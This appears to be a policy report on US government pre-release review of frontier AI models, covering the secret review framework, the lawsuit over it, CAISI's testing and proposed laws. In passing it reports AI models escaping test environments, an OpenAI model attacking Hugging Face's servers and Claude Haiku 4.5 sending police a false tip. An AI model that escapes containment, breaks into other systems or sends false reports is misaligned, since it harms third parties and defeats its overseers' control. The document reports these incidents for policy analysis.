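The secrecy also undermines a framework that relies on companies volunteering. Semafor found that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer, because they knew too little about what the review involved. The White House may not mind much, since the framework seems likely to exclude many companies with less advanced models anyway. But a small developer can catch up within months, and would then enter its first review knowing far less about the process than OpenAI or Anthropic.

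### The review of Astra

OpenAI's next big model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that a company publicly confirmed submitting for review after officials finished the framework. Altman said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", and called it productive (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*). The company began a phased rollout on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

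Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated critical for cyber capability, a higher level than GPT-5.6's. So the model that OpenAI itself considered more dangerous reached the market with less public friction. Altman may have been right that the process would be smoother. OpenAI may also have learned what officials wanted and built it in beforehand, or officials may have asked for changes that neither side has mentioned. Altman's "of course" could mean that OpenAI, as a responsible company, was willing to have its model checked, or that it didn't think it could realistically refuse.

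Outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through the review. CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results, or even say that a review took place. Google said on 21 July, before the framework was ready, that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

Later in September OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI presented this as its own choice, which suggests that a model can stay off the market without a request from officials.

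### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, after ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had produced no records. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has built a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and has never said which law allows it.

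The group asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It also asked the court to act quickly, because developers release new models every few weeks and each release is another chance to apply rules that outsiders cannot see. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group sought disclosure by 30 September.

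Protect Democracy also argued that keeping the government's review secret could hinder outside safety research. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. The group said these researchers could not know whether the government's review tests for such failures, so they might duplicate its work or miss the same problems it does.

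The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four agencies that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Protect Democracy posted the letter along with the government's index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries, which cover 30 records and 60 pages:

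| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; an information-sharing law; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; an information-sharing law; confidential business information |

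The group had asked for the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in July, but the index lists nothing described that way.

The national security exemption claimed for the framework protects only information classified under an executive order, but the official who spoke to Axios on 3 August treated the framework as unclassified. The document is dated 31 July, before the official spoke, so either the official was mistaken or someone later classified at least part of it.

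When Protect Democracy asked for records that identify the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government listed this draft order. The draft dates from three days after Trump called off the signing, and it apparently contains a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. If no better record exists, officials may never have tied the framework to a particular statute. They may not have needed to, since the government needs little legal power to accept a model that a company offers, although it would need a statute to stop the company from selling it.

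The most revealing records of what officials did are the 28 messages in which they told developers which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day Axios reported the request to OpenAI and more than five weeks before officials finished the framework. The latest came two weeks after Astra's rollout began. Officials therefore did not limit customer vetting to one improvised launch in June, although the index does not name the models involved.

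The government has a reasonable case for withholding part of these messages, because it based the partner lists on confidential customer lists, and OpenAI would not want Anthropic to see its customers' names. Officials could black out the names and release the rest, which might show what criteria they applied, but they replied that no part of any record could reasonably be separated and released. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

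### The White House accord and the task force

The accord of 29 September takes a different approach, because it asks companies to check themselves. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page document with Trump. It contains four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
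2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problem.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees repairs.

Suppose a model under test reaches the open internet and probes another company's server. The monitoring in the first layer should catch it. If it doesn't, the internal team or the auditor should find the fault in the monitoring, and the board committee should make sure someone fixes it. The Hugging Face attack was roughly this kind of failure, so the accord addresses a real weakness that a review shortly before launch could easily miss.

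The four layers don't require a company to show a model to the government or to wait for an answer. The accord also doesn't establish a common testing method or auditor, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. Signatories agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

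On 4 October Trump put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of coordinating federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had pressed for tighter control of frontier models in the spring. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In principle, developers now have a clearer place to take a problem than they had in June, when Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices were all involved. But Trump did not say in his announcement that the task force would decide on releases.

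Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the promises companies made to Biden in 2023, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to find out whether the auditor is competent.

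### Stated policy and practice

The way the White House has conducted the review since June differs from its description of the review on most of the points that matter to a developer planning a launch.

| | Stated policy | Practice from June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A voluntary process under Order 14409, which disclaims any licence | Export controls for Anthropic; for OpenAI, a request with no statute cited |
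| Threshold | A classified measure of cyber skill | "Mythos-like" capability in June, before the measure was due; undefined terms in the August framework |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | About a month of previews for GPT-5.6, then 13 days of limited release; no published figure for Astra |
| Who decides | The NSA director decides what is covered; the company decides when to release | Two White House offices asked for the limit, Lutnick wanted wide agreement, CAISI tested, and officials approved customers |
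| Publication | Benchmark and threshold classified; no rule on the framework | Officials withheld the framework and all 30 records |
| Appeal | None; the order creates no enforceable rights | Private talks with senior officials |

Policy and practice are closest on the time limit. Officials seem to have kept roughly to a matter of weeks, and the order set no limit on the later stage, when only trusted partners have a model. Policy and practice differ most on who decides whether to release a model. If that decision rested entirely with the companies, Lutnick would not have needed to make sure that every relevant part of the government approved.

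On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to the heads of the two White House offices about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Those evaluations might have filled some of the gap on publication. If the reports are correct, the public lost one of its few sources of information about government testing in the same week that officials asked OpenAI to wait for more testing.

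### The case for calling it de facto licensing

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, thought from the start that the June order would lead to de facto licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote that events had proved him right. He added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that the administration did not seem to know either.

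As Ball describes it, the arrangement sounds worse than ordinary licensing. A company seeking a licence to sell a medicine can read the standard it must meet and prepare for it, whereas OpenAI had to learn what would satisfy officials from one conversation after another. A week before the request to OpenAI, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

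Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the big question since 12 June had been whether the government had singled Anthropic out or adopted a new policy for the whole industry. To Lee, the request to OpenAI showed that Anthropic was not a special case.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest argument that the review is not voluntary in practice. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together did. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic turned every later request into an implicit threat. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, lost its best products overnight, and that very likely influenced the decision.

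Conner also worries about favouritism. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but because the partner lists are secret, an excluded organisation might not know it had grounds to complain. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with allied governments.

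### The case against

The White House's best evidence that the review is voluntary is that the companies agreed to it. OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic, and Altman later said officials seemed to share his goals. OpenAI also had commercial and reputational reasons to welcome a review. If a criminal used GPT-5.6 to shut down a hospital, the company would be in a much stronger position if government specialists had examined the model first.

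Consent given soon after the Fable 5 order is weak evidence that the review is voluntary, though, because a company would consent whether it liked the review or feared the alternative. OpenAI's objections in June suggest that it would have launched publicly on 26 June if officials had not asked it to wait, and Altman said that the company had been planning an open launch. His willingness to submit Astra is somewhat better evidence, since the export controls had been gone for two months by then and he had little need to praise the process.

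The delays were short. Thirteen days is far less than the years that drug approval can take, and as far as anyone knows, OpenAI lost no customers permanently. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the review is burdensome, but it doesn't show that the review is voluntary, because even a mandatory review can be quick. A short delay can also matter in this industry. Chilson counted about one release every two weeks in the spring, and at that pace a developer held back for 13 days could easily see a competitor launch first.

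No public document sets a penalty for refusing the review, whereas an ordinary licensing law would punish a company that sold its product without permission. But Commerce does not need a new penalty, because its export control letters already carry criminal ones, and in its letter of 30 June it reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. Even a company that expected to win in court might lose months of sales first. An uncertain penalty can also worry a company more than a fixed one, because its lawyers can estimate the cost of a fixed one.

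Defenders of the review have a stronger argument when they say it does not cover the whole market. GPT-5.5-Cyber was released without a dispute, and the framework does not cover open-weight models. If this is licensing, it applies only to a handful of closed models from a few companies. Calling it "licensing of AI" would exaggerate its scope, though it could still matter a great deal because those companies build most of the models that worry the government.

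Secrecy protects some things that deserve protection, including the benchmark and the customer lists. That argument concerns how much the public should know. Secrecy doesn't determine whether a process is voluntary, so the argument does little to answer Conner, Ball and Lee's main point.

The evidence for de facto licensing is strongest from 12 June to 9 July. Anthropic legally could not offer Fable 5 to foreigners for most of that time, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 to the public until officials were satisfied. The evidence since August is weaker. The messages about trusted partners suggest that officials were still approving early users in September. Astra's review shows that OpenAI took part, but not that it would have needed a favourable result to launch.

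### Facts that would decide the question

The government's response to a refusal would show more clearly than any document whether the review is voluntary. If a leading developer declined the review, or launched a model over officials' objections, and the government did nothing, the White House's description would be accurate. If Commerce sent another letter within days, few people would still call the review voluntary. No leading developer has publicly taken either step since June, which is consistent with the review being either voluntary or compulsory in practice.

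The messages between OpenAI and the government on 24 and 25 June would also help. They might show that an official mentioned export controls, or that OpenAI's lawyers asked what would happen if the company said no. An explicit threat would show that the review of that launch was not voluntary. Innocuous messages would not rule out pressure, since everyone involved knew what had happened to Fable 5.

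The seven-page framework should clarify how voluntary the review is for later models. It may let a company launch on day 31 whatever the testers have found. It may instead require participants to wait until officials have finished, or to fix whatever officials object to, in which case companies that chose to join would not fully control their launches. The 28 messages would show whether officials ever removed an organisation from a developer's list, and the developer's records would show whether that organisation got the model anyway.

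## Can governments see and judge a model in time?

The US government can test a new model within a month if the developer hands it over. CAISI has done this repeatedly. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a judgement of a Chinese model one week after its launch. But CAISI is small, and nobody is required to act on its findings. Testing before launch also doesn't cover what companies do with models internally, and it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights.

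### CAISI's money, staff and legal standing

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund added about $5 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that a properly equipped unit would spend $13.7 million a year just on monitoring the field and running evaluations, nearly all the money CAISI had. Designing new tests and carrying out CAISI's other duties under the AI Action Plan would bring IFP's estimate to about $84 million.

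UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press figure leaves out the loan. Both imply that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

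The budget also limits how many people CAISI can employ. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing time. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that such specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer nevertheless describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

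The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In November, the Associated Press still gave the annual budget as $10 million.

CAISI has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary can rename or reorganise it at will. A House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would establish it in law, but Congress had not passed it when Kratsios testified. The unit now calls itself CAISSI, and its careers page describes it as a research unit with seventeen tasks under the Action Plan. According to Transformer, neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to its testers.

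CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown in June, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, because it came out of a struggle among people close to the president. The government had specialists who could judge the model, but the officials who shut it down did not have to wait for their judgement.

### Changes of director

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

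Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall led CAISI through the Fable 5 shutdown and the tests of GPT-5.6, then resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July, but the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become CAISI's acting director. Raman still held both jobs in November.

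Even a permanent director might not have had full control of CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to manage it jointly with his department, a senior Commerce official said in the report carried by CNA. The three senior officials the White House planned to move in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

### What developers hand over, and how CAISI tests it

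After the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, CAISI had early access to models from all five leading US developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

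Within a week, the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had instructed CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order. The agreements apparently stayed in force.

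CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how a test can run. CAISI (2026) chose nine sets of tasks before it saw any results. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two of the sets were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on their answers. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its setup. On tasks that required a model to work as an agent, CAISI controlled the supporting software and the amount of text each model could process.

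It then combined the scores with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

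DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model was about two months behind the best American ones, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. An official who relied on the company's choice of tests could easily have concluded that China had almost caught up.

Other tests look more like a real attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The two most capable US models finished it six and seven times. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds could probably break into a small, badly protected company,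 but not necessarily a bank.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this comparison. A model that refuses to write attack code will score badly even if it could have written it, so testers have to remove refusals to measure skill. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal can't get the American models without their outer safeguards, so the practical gap between what the two countries' models offer criminals is smaller than the scores suggest.

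IFP notes that after running a test, evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a task properly or failed because the question was flawed. Agents are even harder to judge because they carry out many steps without supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake it made on the way.

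CAISI and UK AISI published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 seven days after its launch. CAISI needed 22 days for a fuller assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. A 30-day window therefore seems long enough to run existing tests, but it is probably too short for a danger that needs a new test. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials can't create standards and testing methods at the last minute.

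### The order to stop publishing, and what came out afterwards

In the week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Wall Street Journal, via Hindustan Times). CAISI continued to test models and brief other agencies. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

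CAISI resumed publishing in July, at least on Chinese models. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint findings on Kimi K3 six days later. But in August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Action Plan had specifically called for research on that subject.

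The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The article does not mention the July assessments, so it may be describing the June order rather than a second halt. Either way, the public can learn more about Chinese models than about American ones from the work CAISI has published since June. The public learned only from Anthropic, which was not a neutral source, that CAISI's researchers thought well of Fable 5's safeguards.

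### When testing moves to the security agencies

CAISI has worked with the security agencies since Lutnick set it up in its present form in 2025, when the Department of Commerce told it to develop and run tests with the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community. In 2026, control began to shift toward those agencies. The June order gave the decision on covered models to the director of the NSA, and a White House memo on national security that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

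The most obvious drawback of such a move is that an intelligence agency would probably keep most of its findings secret. A civilian unit can share its findings with outside researchers, who can then check the methods and repeat the tests. Companies and civil society groups would also find it harder to challenge a secret evaluation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that security agencies tend to favour central control, have little experience of regulating American businesses, and struggle to adapt to commercial technology.

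Developers already know CAISI and might cooperate less with an intelligence agency. OpenAI argued in June for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter diverts attention from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

This also has benefits. The NSA knows attack methods that CAISI's staff may never see, and a powerful agency can get a president's attention. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI's staff closer to Trump could bring them more influence and perhaps more money. But CAISI could already test models in classified settings under the May agreements, so the government did not have to give up civilian testing to use secret knowledge.

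Testing has not moved entirely out of CAISI, which ran the extra tests of GPT-5.6. Transformer cites reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary framework. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The careers page still lists the unit as reporting to the director of NIST.

### Models inside companies

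Reviewing a model before launch does little to control what it does while the developer is using it internally. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July during internal tests, and OpenAI disclosed the attack in the same week that CAISI and UK AISI published their findings on Kimi K3. Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and help from open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

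By August, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on their own in hacking incidents. MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) reports that nineteen House Democrats asked for the companies' chief executives to testify. Khanna's letter describes a similar failure that month, when Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet while outsiders were measuring its performance.

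Anthropic disclosed another case in October. During the summer, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's weaker models and had been on the market for months, so it would not have been an obvious candidate for a review of frontier models.

By the time the 30-day window opens, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. A review could catch a tendency to break out of test environments if testers look for it, but it would come too late to prevent anything the model had already done. A model the company never plans to release might not enter the review at all. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could see much more than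 a government tester who receives a nearly finished product, but OpenAI decides how much access to give them.

### Open weights and the size of the American lead

For open-weight models from China, the US government's realistic choice is how to prepare, because it can't delay the release. It therefore needs to know how far these models trail the American ones. The estimates depend on what the testers measure:

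| Model | Date | Closest earlier US model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Evaluated April 2026 | GPT-5, overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Released 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Released 16 June 2026 | Opus 4.6, hacking only | 4 months |

CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Kimi K3 beat it a month later, though the testers still placed Kimi K3 well below the leading American models on hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

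Defenders have roughly those four to seven months before anyone can download a model with a skill that first appeared in a closed American one. For Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, that period ends between early August and early November. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed it slightly behind the American models, so the estimate held up fairly well.

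Users can remove the stronger safeguards, but the delay gave defenders two weeks' warning. With Kimi K3, defenders had about eleven days between the launch on 16 July and the planned release of the weights. The government testers published their findings four days before the planned release, early enough to be useful, even though no American official could have stopped Moonshot. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

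CAISI also needs outside organizations to provide the machines for testing these models. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. If testers send their questions to the Chinese developer's own service instead, the developer might see what they are testing.

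### How much changes during a review

METR, the research organisation that also studied the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

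Task length would grow by 21% during a 30-day review and by a factor of about 100, or 6.7 doublings, during two years of lawmaking. METR put task length at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Those two figures imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, which is longer than the one used here, so the table shows both.

| Period | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 4.2 months |
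|---|---|---|
| 13 days (limited release of GPT-5.6) | 9% | 7% |
| 30 days (maximum review window) | 21% | 18% |
| 60 days (time to design the review) | 46% | 38% |
| Two years (passing a law) | about 100-fold | about 50-fold |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference to the projected task length over a one-month review, but over the two years a law can take, the slower rate gives half the length that the faster one does. Starting from 27 hours, task length would grow to about 33 hours in a month and, at the faster rate, to about 2,700 hours in two years, which is more than a year of full-time work. A test designed for today's models could therefore still be useful at the end of a review. A law that names a particular test or score could be out of date before it takes effect, which is a good reason to let a regulator update such details.

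METR's trend may not hold for biology or for persuading people, because its tasks are mostly software tasks and the recent ones have answers that a computer can check. Nobody knows whether the trend will last two more years. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable. Task length doesn't directly measure danger, since a short task can be very harmful and a long one harmless.

The 21% also measures growth in the best models on the market, not in the model under review, which may barely change in a month. A model that looks exceptional to testers on day one may have a rival by day 30, and holding it back then achieves less.

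### Incident reports and emergency plans

In the days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force from several agencies, according to IFP. By December 2026, coordination looked somewhat better. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking, and large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. However, agreeing on a joint warning is easier than agreeing to restrict a company's product.

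The government's channels for reporting AI incidents deal mainly with software flaws and attacks. GOLD EAGLE coordinates reports of flaws among federal agencies, but NDTV noted that CAISI was not among its named participants. If criminals used AI to attack a bank or a power company, the victim would report it to the planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would alert others so they could fix the same weakness. IFP expects that CAISI could contribute very little to the center without a larger budget.

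Neither channel is an obvious place for a developer to report that its own model has escaped from a test. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* lists mandatory incident reporting to Congress among the measures that might win very large majorities after the November elections, so no such federal duty existed yet.

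An emergency plan for a dangerous model would need to settle who calls the developer, who can order a shutdown, and what evidence that person needs. An exercise could then reveal practical problems with little effort. If officials had spent an afternoon rehearsing the June order with a developer, they would probably have discovered that a ban on foreign users would shut out Americans too, and that switching a model off takes hours.

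## What can Congress, the states and existing US regulators do?

Congress could pass a law setting out when the government may hold back an AI model, but by early December 2026 it had not. Two House bills would let a cabinet secretary restrict or shut down a model, but both lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. California requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it cannot stop a launch. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can use older consumer protection laws, mostly after a product has harmed someone.

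### Why no federal law covers a release

A president cannot fill the gap alone. An executive order can create new duties or penalties only under powers that a statute already grants, as De Mooy explains. Congress wrote the available statutes, on exports and defence production, for other purposes. The Center for American Progress therefore finds that Congress did not explicitly authorise the way officials held back models in the summer of 2026, though it accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

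Congress also started late. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. That changed only after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Pressure on Congress peaked in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The House had one working week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump said on 14 September that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring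 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says this suggests he would not sign new rules. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's having to rely in June on export rules that probably did not cover most of Fable 5's users.

### The main proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Sponsors | Trigger | Power over a model | Main checks | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
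| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), with four others | Training with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $50 million | None; the developer decides on release | Not applicable | Discussion draft, 4 June |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Rep. Moran (R) | Developer learns of a dangerous capability or incident | None; the developer must report | Limits on how governments may use reports | In House committee, July |
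| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, with four others | Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Time limits, hearing, court review, notice to Congress | In House committee, September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | A serious incident has already happened | Anything from suspending accounts to full shutdown | Petition, court review, report to Congress | Introduced 23 July |
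| Senate proposal | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Government considers a model unsafe | Block a release | Companies could go to federal court | Under negotiation, September |

Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The 269-page draft also covers AI's effects on workers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its release provisions rely on disclosure. Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a developer would publish a report on a new model's risks before or when it releases the model. A large developer would also publish its method for deciding whether to release a model, but would still make that decision itself.

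The draft would do more for government testing. It would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. It would also guarantee CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy. That might matter as much as the money, since CAISI's specialists seem to have had little influence on the decision to shut down Fable 5.

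The draft, published two months after Mythos, also has a surprising gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal used a model as a hacking tool and directed each step would fall outside the definition.

In return for the new federal duties, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks the limit on states makes it harmful on balance.

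#### Reporting dangerous capabilities

Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which developers and models the law covers. Those developers would then report within seven days of learning, for example, that a model had tried to evade human control or could seriously help an attack on critical infrastructure. They would also report near misses that only luck had kept from causing harm.

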